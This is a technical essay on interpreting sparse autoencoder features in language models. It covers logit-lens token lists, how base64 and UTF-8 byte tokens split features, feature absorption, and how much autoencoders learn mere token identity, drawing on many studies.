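In a deeper model, a feature's top tokens may describe the text that activates it rather than the text it makes more likely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured both relationships in Gemma 2, using 100 features sampled from each layer and the 20 top logit-lens tokens for each feature. An input score measured how often the feature fired most strongly on one of those tokens, and an output score measured whether amplifying the feature made those tokens likely to come next.

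Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. The top five tokens for one feature in layer 8 were all various spellings of "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified this feature strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". Similarly, an early feature that detects "fr" could have "fr" at the top of its list without making "fr" any more likely to come next.

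In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights alone to separate what a feature recognises from what it promotes. They compared the encoder's weights with the vectors through which the model reads tokens to find the first, and the feature's direction with the unembedding matrix to find the second. They then counted the features whose top tokens formed a coherent group.

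In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that promoted a coherent group of tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share that recognised such a group was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the two methods gave similar results. Both shares were high in the early and late layers and lower in between.

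To check the promoted tokens, Liu and Deng ablated features that had passed their test in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. The median change in the logit of a feature's top token was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features that had failed. This confirms that the first token on the list is usually meaningful, but it doesn't cover tokens further down. Their definition of a coherent group also requires the top tokens to have similar spellings, so a base64 feature that promotes "zf", "mF" and "Gp" would probably fail even if its weights were correct.

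### When a token is missing from the list

If "fr" is missing from a list of a feature's top ten tokens, that shows only that at least ten tokens have higher weights. A reader with the full set of weights can conclude more about the one-layer model's Arabic feature, because the weights of its important tokens form a separate group, and tokens outside that group get little direct boost. The base64 feature's weights have no such separation. Its top ten would omit "fr" whether the feature had no direct effect on "fr" or raised its logit by the ideal amount, so the omission doesn't help the reader tell which is true.

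Testing a whole set of tokens is more informative than reading only the top ones. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, did this for features in GPT-2 small. The top tokens of feature 89 suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters after a space. When they compared the weights of all tokens in capitals with the rest, they found that the feature promoted capitalised tokens of many lengths.

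The same approach could reveal a boost too small to see in any single token. If the noise is independent across tokens and has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 400 shared base64 tokens has a standard error of 0.05, so an average boost of 0.5 would be obvious. The comparison tokens should be equally common and equally likely to begin with a space or a capital, because Bloom and Lin found features that separate tokens by these properties alone. Researchers also have to choose the sets in advance, and overlapping sets can mislead. For example, one feature seemed to promote both past participles and past-tense verbs, but many English verbs have the same form for both.

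In a deeper model, readers can infer even less from a missing token. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a model may rely on information that never appears among the top-ranked tokens. Liu and Deng found features that mainly change where the next layer's attention goes, an effect that no list of promoted tokens would show. The order of the list can also mislead. When Arad and colleagues amplified a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose top token was "contact", the model repeatedly produced "lenses", which was near the bottom of the list of 20.

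The tokens with the highest logit weights are the ones a feature promotes most, and they can differ from the tokens that activate it. One feature in the 2023 study fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text and promotes words such as "denominator". Similarly, a base64 feature could fire on "fr" even if "fr" is not among the tokens it promotes most.

A researcher can test whether a feature helps to predict "fr" by ablating the feature at positions in base64 text where "fr" comes next. If the probability of "fr" does not fall, the feature isn't helping to predict it there, wherever "fr" ranks among the feature's logit weights.

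## How do token boundaries split one kind of text among several features?

Ablating a base64 feature can leave a prediction unchanged because a different feature covers that part of base64. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same model. The autoencoder with 512 features had a single base64 feature, A/0/45, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The one with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

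| Feature | Fires mainly on | Where the distinction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | Letters in base64 | The tokeniser |
| A/1/2364 | Digits in base64 | The tokeniser |
| A/1/1544 | Base64 that encodes readable text | The encoded data |

Together, the three seem to cover the same tokens as A/0/45. They also promote similar tokens, and their directions lie close together.

### Digits in base64

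The digit feature and the letter feature promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. Each character in random base64 is independent of the one before it, so the lower weights can't be explained by a digit making the next character less likely to be a digit.

Bricken and colleagues traced the effect to the tokeniser, which merges adjacent digits. It splits "Bq89mp" into Bq, 89, mp and never into Bq, 8, 9, mp. If the current token is the single digit "8", the next token can't be the single digit "9", because the tokeniser would have merged the two.

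The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a simplified tokeniser that has the 64 base64 characters and all 100 two-digit pairs, and that pairs digits from left to right.

| Current token | Next is a single digit | Next is a two-digit token | Next is a letter or symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or symbol | 13.2% | 2.4% | 84.4% |
| Two digits | 13.2% | 2.4% | 84.4% |
| Single digit | 0% | 0% | 100% |

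After a single digit, digits become impossible, so the probability of each letter rises from 1/64 to 1/54. With real tokenisers, a two-digit token can follow a single digit. For example, if "90" merged earlier in training than "89", then "890" can become 8, 90. Real tokenisers rule out only two single digits in a row.

Token boundaries also affect how models predict ordinary words. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the open model OLMo2. After "Hello wor", the model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03, which is 60 times as high, although the shorter prompt contains less information. The tokeniser always turns " world" into one token, so the model never saw " wor" followed by "ld" in training. In general, a BPE tokeniser can produce a sequence of tokens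 only if it would produce every adjacent pair in it.

About one position in 41 of random base64 starts a pair of digits, but the digit feature's low logit weights for digits could suggest that such pairs are rarer. Counting character pairs in the raw text would reveal the mistake. A stronger test would be to retrain the model with a tokeniser that never merges digits, which should make the low weights disappear. Researchers who build test inputs by joining tokens directly also need to be careful, because the token "8" followed by the token "9" never occurs in the model's training data.

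The same rule applies to letters. If "fr" is in the vocabulary, the token "f" is never followed by the token "r". Yet Bricken and colleagues do not describe a separate base64 feature for each letter. A likely reason is that the excluded tokens differ from one letter to the next, whereas every single-digit token excludes the same ten digits, so one feature can cover all the digits.

### Base64 that encodes text

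The third feature, A/1/1544, puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg". This is the base64 encoding of six spaces. A space is the byte 00100000, and three of them make 24 bits, which base64 divides into groups of six:

001000 000010 000000 100000

These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g.

The team then decoded the strongest examples for all three features. Only those for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decoded to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation.

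Encoded ASCII differs from random base64 however the text is tokenised. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero, so in each group of four base64 characters, three of the 24 bits are always zero. The first character of a group is therefore always a capital letter or a lowercase letter from a to f. In random data, the same three bits are all zero in one group in eight on average, and the chance of this happening in five groups in a row is about 1 in 33,000. A model with a different tokeniser could therefore still benefit from distinguishing the two kinds of base64.

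### Characters split into bytes

Text in other scripts is similarly split among features. In UTF-8, a character outside ASCII consists of a leading byte followed by one to three continuation bytes. *MYTE* (2024) gives the range of continuation bytes as 80 to BF.

In the 2023 model, A/1/3399 fires on the first bytes of split Arabic letters, which the main Arabic feature usually misses. A/1/1016, the Hebrew feature for the first byte D7, promotes the bytes that can complete a letter. The tokenizer splits most Tamil characters into a two-byte prefix, E0 AE or E0 AF, and a one-byte suffix. In the 512-feature autoencoder, one feature fires on the Tamil prefixes and another on the suffixes, so the two alternate through a passage.

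The features for Chinese text divide tokens according to what can come next, as they do for digits in base64. Common Chinese characters have their own tokens, while rarer ones are split across several. One feature fires on both complete characters and the last part of split ones, which look nothing alike but can both be followed by a new character. Another fires only on the first part of split characters, where the next token has to continue the character.

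Continuation bytes reveal very little about the script. The byte A3, which ends both a Tamil and an Arabic letter, also ends letters in at least four other scripts:

| Bytes | Character | Script |
|---|---|---|
| C3 A3 | ã | Latin |
| CE A3 | Σ | Greek |
| D0 A3 | У | Cyrillic |
| D7 A3 | ף | Hebrew |
| D8 A3 | أ | Arabic |
| E0 AE A3 | ண | Tamil |

The byte A3 is typical. The capital and small Russian letters from А to я, except Ё and ё, occupy 64 consecutive positions in Unicode. There are also 64 continuation bytes, so each one ends exactly one of these letters. Every byte that ends a letter in Arabic, Hebrew or Tamil therefore also ends a Russian letter.

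A character's first bytes identify the group of languages it belongs to. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) uses them to classify incomplete characters, by calculating which characters could still result. A feature that fires on the byte A3 only in Arabic has to use the token before it, which the one-layer model can do through attention.

Models seem to need extra training to learn which bytes can follow which. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained a model with 355 million parameters on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The model's ability to predict text in general levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but its output didn't become reliably valid UTF-8 until 4.2 billion. The study measured generated text, so it doesn't show which features were responsible.

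The alternation between prefix and suffix also depends on the vocabulary. Land and Arnett trained a Thai tokeniser with 64,000 tokens, of which 42,831 mixed whole and partial characters. Early merges had joined common letters to E0 B8, the first two bytes of the next letter. Such a token completes one character and starts another, so a model using this tokeniser would probably need a different set of features.

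### When a narrow feature takes over

Some gaps look arbitrary, unlike those in the base64 and Arabic features, which follow rules that a person can state. *A is for Absorption* examined a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short". A different feature fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants.

To test whether the "short" feature had taken over the spelling information, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect words starting with S, which gave them a direction for that property. The "short" feature points about a fifth as much along this direction as the main S feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the S direction from the feature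 and ablated what was left, the effect was not significant.

They call it absorption when a narrow feature takes over cases that a broad one should cover. They distinguish this from harmless splitting, such as when layer 0 has one feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L", which are easy to recognise and combine.

The cause is the autoencoder's penalty on activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of activation. A single feature pointing midway between them needs an activation of only √2, so its penalty is 1.41λ, and it reconstructs the word equally well. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *C²R* that the penalty favours such mixing in general. Training also favours mixing in autoencoders that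 instead limit the number of active features, because one feature uses less of the limit than two.

By this reasoning, the digit feature in base64 is also a case of absorption, although Bricken and colleagues describe it as splitting. The letter feature does not fire on digits, and the digit feature promotes base64 tokens by itself. A broad feature could instead fire on all base64 tokens, including digits, while another feature lowered the logits of digits after a digit.

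It's less clear whether the model or the autoencoder is responsible for the split. Bricken and colleagues, discussing other features tied to one token in one context, suggested that the activation penalty might be splitting something the model represents more simply. But they thought it likely that the model itself keeps some of these features separate, because this allows sharper predictions than adding up independent effects. That argument seems weak for digits. Two single-digit tokens can't be adjacent in any kind of text, so the model could learn one general rule and add it to its base64 prediction.

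### How common absorption is

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in autoencoders with more features or fewer active at once. Its measure is conservative because it counts a case only when the letter's own features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, so it misses cases where absorption is spread across several features.

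Jin and colleagues compared four designs on the first-letter task. Batch TopK limits the average number of active features. OrtSAE also penalises features with similar directions, and C²R penalises cases where similar features split a concept between them across a batch of examples. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested sets of features, and the smallest set must reconstruct the activations on its own.

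| Design | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs, and the uncertainty ranges for OrtSAE and C²R overlap. Matryoshka had the lowest rates on Gemma and Llama but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. Even the worst rate on Qwen3 is far below the best on the other two models, so the choice of model matters at least as much as the design, though the study doesn't explain why.

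C²R might merge the letter and digit features back into one base64 feature, since their directions are similar. It might also merge in the feature for encoded text, even though that feature reflects a real difference. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could suppress real distinctions between features with moderately aligned directions.

### Why larger autoencoders split token types

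A formula from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, helps to explain why one base64 feature became three. They use "absorption" for nearly the reverse process, in which several narrow features collapse into a broad one. Suppose k related concepts are present at once, and each consists of a shared direction of length 1 plus a part of its own with length α. The autoencoder pays λ for each active feature. Separate features cost kλ and reconstruct the activations exactly. A single shared feature costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

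λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two concepts present and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1. With only one present, there is no threshold, because the autoencoder incurs a penalty for one active feature either way and the separate feature has no error.

Types of token are always in this last situation, because the current token can't be both a letter and a single digit. An autoencoder with enough features should therefore give each type its own, while one with only 512 has to use fewer for them. The formula is only a rough guide to the 2023 autoencoders, because it compares just two extreme strategies and their training penalises the strength of activation rather than the number of active features. In simulations, the formula predicted the switch between strategies to within 15% in all 30 settings, and trained autoencoders came close to the prediction in 12 of 16.

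### Examining the features together

The tokens that a feature misses can suggest why it misses them. Missing digits or first bytes suggests that a token boundary is the cause, while missing particular words, such as "short", suggests absorption.

Features that divide a context between them rarely fire on the same token, so correlating activations won't reveal which features fire instead. Looking for features with similar directions works better, as does training a smaller autoencoder and checking which features in the larger one fire where the smaller one's single broad feature does. Bricken and colleagues used a smaller autoencoder this way to interpret the three base64 features.

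Ablation also has to cover the whole group of features. Turning off the letter feature has no effect on the prediction made at a digit where that feature is at zero, so an experimenter who ablated it alone could wrongly conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on the text being base64. Ablating only the main Arabic feature could mislead in the same way at the first byte of a letter.

Some splits follow no clear rule. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes autoencoders that divided a single yes-or-no property of a sentence among ten or more features, each firing on a small set of examples with no clear meaning in common. Autoencoders trained with other random seeds or on other data produced similar features more often than chance would predict. A split that recurs across autoencoders is therefore not enough to show that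 the model draws a meaningful distinction.

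## How much of what a sparse autoencoder learns is token identity?

A feature that researchers have labelled "base64" might only detect tokens such as "zF", which are common in base64 and rare elsewhere. The label would pass many checks because the feature's strongest examples would all be base64. Researchers could find the error by testing a token that also appears in other contexts, such as "fr", because the feature would respond to it in the same way in a language tag and in base64.

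Some features in the 2023 model seem to follow a single token. When Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with few features, many fired strongly on one token, apparently wherever it occurred. One such token is " P" (with its preceding space), which the tokeniser produces when it splits a word such as "Pattern" into " P" and "attern". The team found this odd because a model can learn what tends to follow " P" from pairs of adjacent tokens, without using its MLP.

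Bricken and colleagues attributed this to feature splitting. They argued that the model has many features for " P", each for a different context, and that only larger autoencoders separate them. In one of the larger ones, over a hundred features responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. These "token-in-context" features differ in which tokens they promote as well as in where they fire. The feature for "the" in mathematical text, mentioned earlier, comes from the autoencoder with 512 features and promotes general words. In the autoencoder with 16,384 features, "the" in machine-learning text has its own feature, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and "the" in abstract algebra has another, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

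If this explanation is right, a single-token feature combines several more precise features. But an autoencoder might also learn single-token features just because common tokens recur often in its training data, regardless of how the model uses them.

### Networks with random weights

To see how much of the structure comes from the text alone, the 2023 team shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their trained model and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. The autoencoder still learned many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or code, and the team could not interpret them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

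A random network can produce single-token features because it still gives each token a consistent vector. The autoencoder can reconstruct that vector with one feature dedicated to the token.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. In a further control, they replaced a token's vector with new random noise each time the token appeared, so the vector no longer identified the token. A larger language model then explained 100 features from each autoencoder and used the explanations in the fuzzing test described earlier.

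In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Only the control with fresh noise scored near chance. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough for a good score. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the 2023 results.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of its activation that fall on each token in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

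−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is zero if it fires on only one token, and 2.3 nats if it fires equally on ten. This entropy rose with depth in trained models but tended to stay low in random networks. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise found little similarity between features from a trained Pythia model and those from a randomised copy.

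The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is a poor measure of how much the feature depends on context. A feature for "die" in German text has zero entropy because it fires on only one token, yet the model must use the surrounding words to distinguish it from the English verb. A feature that simply detects any of twenty base64 tokens has high entropy but may use no context.

### Counting token features in GPT-2

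In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated how common token features are in a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. These autoencoders take as input the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. It begins as the token's embedding, so token identity is easier to find there than in the MLP activations used in the 2023 study.

They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Some features must count towards both figures. They labelled nine of the first 21 features in layer 8 with a single token, including "told", "example" and the fragments "L" and "Ste", and four more with a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

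Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the learning of token identity to an imbalance in the training data. Some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. Autoencoders are trained to minimise average error, which falls most when they reconstruct these frequent sequences accurately. In their measurements, the more common a token was, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed it. The last few tokens also determine most of the residual stream, even in later layers, so a feature that recognises them already gives a close reconstruction.

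Part of the evidence comes from running every vocabulary entry through the model with no text before it. In layer 8, 76% of features activated on at least one of these isolated tokens. However, a context feature could do so too. With the frequencies used earlier, "zF" on its own makes base64 over 2,000 times more likely, so a feature that tracks the probability of base64 should activate on that token alone. This test shows that a token can activate a feature without context, but the feature may still take context into account when there is some.

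### A lookup table for tokens

To free features from reconstructing tokens, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the autoencoder a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + v(t)

where v(t) is the table's vector for the current token t. Each vector starts as the model's activation for that token in isolation, and training then adjusts it. The encoder stays the same, so features can still respond to particular tokens, but they gain less by doing so.

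In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones did, while using about 25% fewer active features. At around 30 active features per token, that would be seven or eight fewer, so one table entry replaces several features. Fewer than 5% of the remaining features activated strongly on any single token. The method also helped in Pythia 1.4B, where it cut the loss added by reconstruction at layer 12 from 7.6% to 4.5%, although those autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens.

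There is much less evidence that the remaining features are richer. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each autoencoder on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning).

| Autoencoder | Mean complexity without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The public autoencoders, which have no table, scored 2.5 on the same scale. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from comparing the new design with weak baselines. Dooms and Wilhelm call the scores preliminary.

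For a token with two uses, a fixed vector can supply only what the uses have in common. Suppose the model represents "fr" as u + F in a language tag and as u + B in base64, where F and B are perpendicular and have length 1. If nine in ten occurrences are language tags, the single vector with the lowest average squared error is

u + 0.9F + 0.1B

On its own, this vector leaves a squared error of 0.02 in a language tag and 1.62 in base64. A general base64 feature can add the missing B but can't remove the unwanted F, and a French feature can't subtract F because activations are never negative, so the autoencoder would need a special correction for "fr" in base64. It could avoid this by keeping the table entry close to u, but then it would need an active French feature in every language tag.

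Either way, the features still have to identify how a token is being used, and some appear to do so. One of the first 25 features of an autoencoder with a table is for a single letter inside a Polish word, a context that a table entry for the letter alone could not represent. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences. This would identify the use in "et al.", but not in "/fr", which occurs both in web addresses and in base64.

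### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

A more direct way to test whether a feature responds to a context or to its tokens is to put the tokens in a different context. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that seemed to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of a model, a middle or late layer, and a set of reasoning texts, they selected the 100 features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. In Gemma 3 4B, features in the middle layers depended less on a few tokens than features in early or late layers did.

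For each feature, they listed the tokens that activated it most on reasoning text and inserted three of them into unrelated passages of 64 tokens. They placed the tokens at the start, spread them through the passage or substituted them for random words. They also tried pairs, triples and tokens accompanied by their usual preceding words. They then measured the effect as

d = (mean activation with insertion − mean without) / standard deviation

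Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features had an effect of at least 0.2, a threshold that includes weak effects. The table averages the 14 configurations in the main results.

| Effect of inserting tokens | d | Average share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 26% |

If activations followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2 would mean that a random passage with inserted tokens activated the feature more than a random passage without them only 56% of the time. For an effect size of 0.8, it would be 71%. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest result across the insertion methods, which raises the totals.

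If a feature activates more strongly when there is more evidence for a concept, we should expect some of these effects. "Wait" is common where a writer reconsiders a step, so it is weak evidence of reasoning even in a notice that asks visitors to wait by the entrance. A feature that tracks the probability of reasoning should therefore activate a little on the notice. The classification compares passages with and without the inserted tokens, so it can't show whether this activation is as strong as in real reasoning. The feature follows the token if "wait" activates it equally in both places, but context matters a great deal if the activation is only a tenth as strong in the notice.

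Ma and colleagues ran a second test on the context-dependent features. They used Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detects, then to write non-reasoning texts that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that shouldn't. A non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if it reached half the feature's highest activation on real reasoning, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested met the team's criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems.

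This procedure searches for failures over as many as ten rounds, so it is very hard to pass. Running it on a feature with a well-defined context, such as the Arabic one, would show whether any feature can. The result also applies only to single features, and Ma and colleagues allow that information about reasoning may be spread over many.

### Why sparsity favours recurring tokens

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect token detectors. They model a reasoning activation as the sum of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. The cue lies along one direction with strength a. The variation has an average squared length of b² and spreads evenly over many other directions.

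In this idealised setting, with the usual penalty of λ per unit of activation, shrinking the strength along every direction by λ/2 and setting anything smaller than λ/2 to zero minimises the loss. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue falls from 1 to 0.75, which leaves 56% of its squared length. About 42% of the variation's squared length remains if it spreads over four directions, each with a typical strength of 0.5, but only about 0.2% remains if it spreads over 100 directions, each with a typical strength of 0.1.

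The cue survives because it is always the same, even though it accounts for no more of the activation than the variation does. The same argument should apply to contexts such as French prose, where sentences vary but a few tokens recur. Base64 and DNA are different because their strings use a small alphabet and have little meaning beyond their tokens.

Ma and colleagues assume in their model that the autoencoder already has a perfect set of perpendicular directions, and they do not describe how it learns them in training. They present the model as motivation for their experiments. They also prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active features.

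### Removing single-token features

Token features could be artefacts of the autoencoder or something the model uses. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using 3.9 million features from public autoencoders for six models.

Their first method of finding single-token features uses the 20 tokens that activate each feature most. A feature qualifies if its second-highest activation is at most 70% of its highest, and if at least 60% of the 20 tokens are one word or its variants. The token must also begin with a space, which excludes word fragments. In GPT-2 small, 364 of 294,912 features passed, and 331 of those were in the first layer.

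Without the rule about spaces, 4,227 features would have passed. Most of the candidates therefore track tokens that have no preceding space, including the fragments that unrelated kinds of text are most likely to share.

These are the same public autoencoders that Dooms and Wilhelm studied. In layer 8, Cho and colleagues counted one single-token feature out of 24,576, while Dooms and Wilhelm labelled nine of the first 21 features as single-token. Different definitions explain much of the gap. A feature that responds equally to "recipe" and "recipes" reconstructs a common word, but it fails the test for a dominant activation. The share of features that encode token identity can range from about 0.1% to 45%, depending on the definition.

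For the ablations, Cho and colleagues used a second method, which compares directions instead of activations. It selects features whose direction is unusually close to one token's embedding and much further from the next closest. It doesn't exclude fragments. It takes at most the top 1% of features in each layer, so its counts are a poor measure of how common such features are.

When each feature was removed wherever it fired, the logit of the feature's own token fell significantly more than it did for other features of similar strength in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. Many of the drops were tiny. For one set of autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, the median drop was 0.0024, which reduces the token's odds by about 0.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.37, which reduces them by about 31%.

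The choice of logit also limits what the result means. A feature for "fr" fires when the model has just processed "fr", and the logits at that position are predictions for the next token. The experiment therefore measures whether the feature makes a second "fr" more likely, not whether it helps predict the actual next token. Because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to compute output logits, a direction close to a token's embedding will raise that token's logit unless later layers counteract this.

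Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing single-token features with the other features most closely aligned with a token's embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. But the match was loose, because few other features were as closely aligned with any token's embedding.

The logit lens gives similar results. The token at the top of the logit-lens list was the one that activated the feature most for 89% of the single-token features found by the first method, compared with 12% of other features. Single-token features thus seem to carry much of the token's own embedding, as a detector of token identity would.

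### Abbreviations and numbers

The effect of ablation varied a lot between kinds of token.

| Kind of token | Features | Average change in logit | Share changed by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

The table gives little support for concluding from "fr", an abbreviation, that features for ambiguous tokens matter less, and Cho and colleagues did not test this. Digits also occur in unrelated kinds of text, including base64, dates and code, yet features for numbers have the largest effect. This may simply be because a number can easily follow itself, while an abbreviation rarely does.

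Layer depth is another possible explanation. On Gemma 2 2B, the average drop for one set of autoencoders grew from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter. If abbreviation features tend to be in earlier layers, they would have small effects whether or not their tokens are ambiguous. A fair test would compare abbreviations that have one use with abbreviations that have several, at the same layer and frequency.

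The categories are somewhat ambiguous. Cho and colleagues count "al" as a function word, but the descriptions of its features refer to "et al.", and the same letters also end words and begin Arabic names. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the "al" feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with one autoencoder and by 2.72 with another. Since the model and token were the same, the difference must come from the autoencoder's training.

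### Encoding passages instead of tokens

Another approach is to stop encoding tokens one at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average a model's activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and give the whole chunk one set of feature activations. They tried three designs:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk's own average.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately.
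- Joint-Chunk does both.

They trained all three on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, alongside two token-level autoencoders that had the same number of features and were trained on the same text. They then sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder and counted a feature as high-level if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. By this test, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level design.

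The team also tested features for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. After they removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the passages, while the two token-level autoencoders each detected under 5%. On the original passages, with cue words intact, one of the token-level designs had the best recall across the reasoning types tested. This fits the findings of Ma and colleagues, since a feature that detects cue words works well only when those words are present.

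Averaging over a chunk works well for contexts that last for many tokens. A chunk of base64 is recognizable as a whole, even if each token in it is ambiguous. A language tag is too short to benefit, since three tokens in a chunk of 64 contribute less than 5% of the average. Averaging also gives a single description to a web page that mixes French prose with an encoded image. A researcher could use chunk features to learn what kind of passage surrounds "fr", but not how the model treats that token.

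An average can also reflect word counts. Even a random network gives each token a consistent vector, so averages over its activations would probably separate French from base64. Repeating the random-weights control on chunk-level autoencoders would show how much of their advantage comes from what the model has learned. There is some evidence that Cross-Chunk captures more than word counts. Wang and colleagues used it to match passages from the same document that shared at most a tenth of their words. The correct match was in the top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the better token-level design. All these results come from one layer of one model.

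### Are token features worth studying?

Dooms and Wilhelm call token features uninteresting because they reflect the training text more than the model. The experiments with random weights partly support this view, since an autoencoder can find such features in a network that has learned nothing.

A language model has to represent the current token to predict the next one, so a token feature can describe something the model uses. Cho and colleagues found that removing token features from early layers disturbed the later layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing them from late layers did, which suggests that later computations depend on the early token features.

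Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, go further and argue that a token supplies the direction for the concept it names. Parts of a transformer read information from one another through linear maps. By their theorem, a property that such a map can read in every context must lie in the same subspace in every context. If that subspace is a single direction, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should both point along it. In Llama 3 8B, country names were more similar to descriptions of the same country than to descriptions of others in 91.5% of attention heads. A feature close to a token's embedding might therefore respond to the token's meaning as well as its spelling.

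The argument assumes that each token has one associated concept. It does not determine which direction "die" should supply, because the token is both a German article and an unrelated English verb. The closer a token is to having a single use, the less it matters whether a feature follows the token or the concept.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about labels. If a feature fires on every " P", researchers can reasonably call it a feature for " P", but calling it a feature for the context where " P" is most common is misleading. No single autoencoder's list of features is definitive, either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders for the same layer of Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data from different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features.

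Shared tokens make it misleading to check a feature's label by calculating how much of the feature's variation the current token explains. Suppose a perfect base64 feature has an activation of 5 on every base64 token and zero elsewhere. In a sample with 1,000 occurrences of "zF", 950 of them in base64, and 1,000 of "fr", 10 of them in base64, the token explains 89% of the variance. This makes the feature look like a token detector, although it depends only on the context. Among the occurrences of "fr" alone, the token is constant, so it explains none of the variance. The feature fires on exactly the 10 that are in base64, whereas a token detector would fire on all 1,000 or on none.

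## How does a model work out which use of a token is meant?

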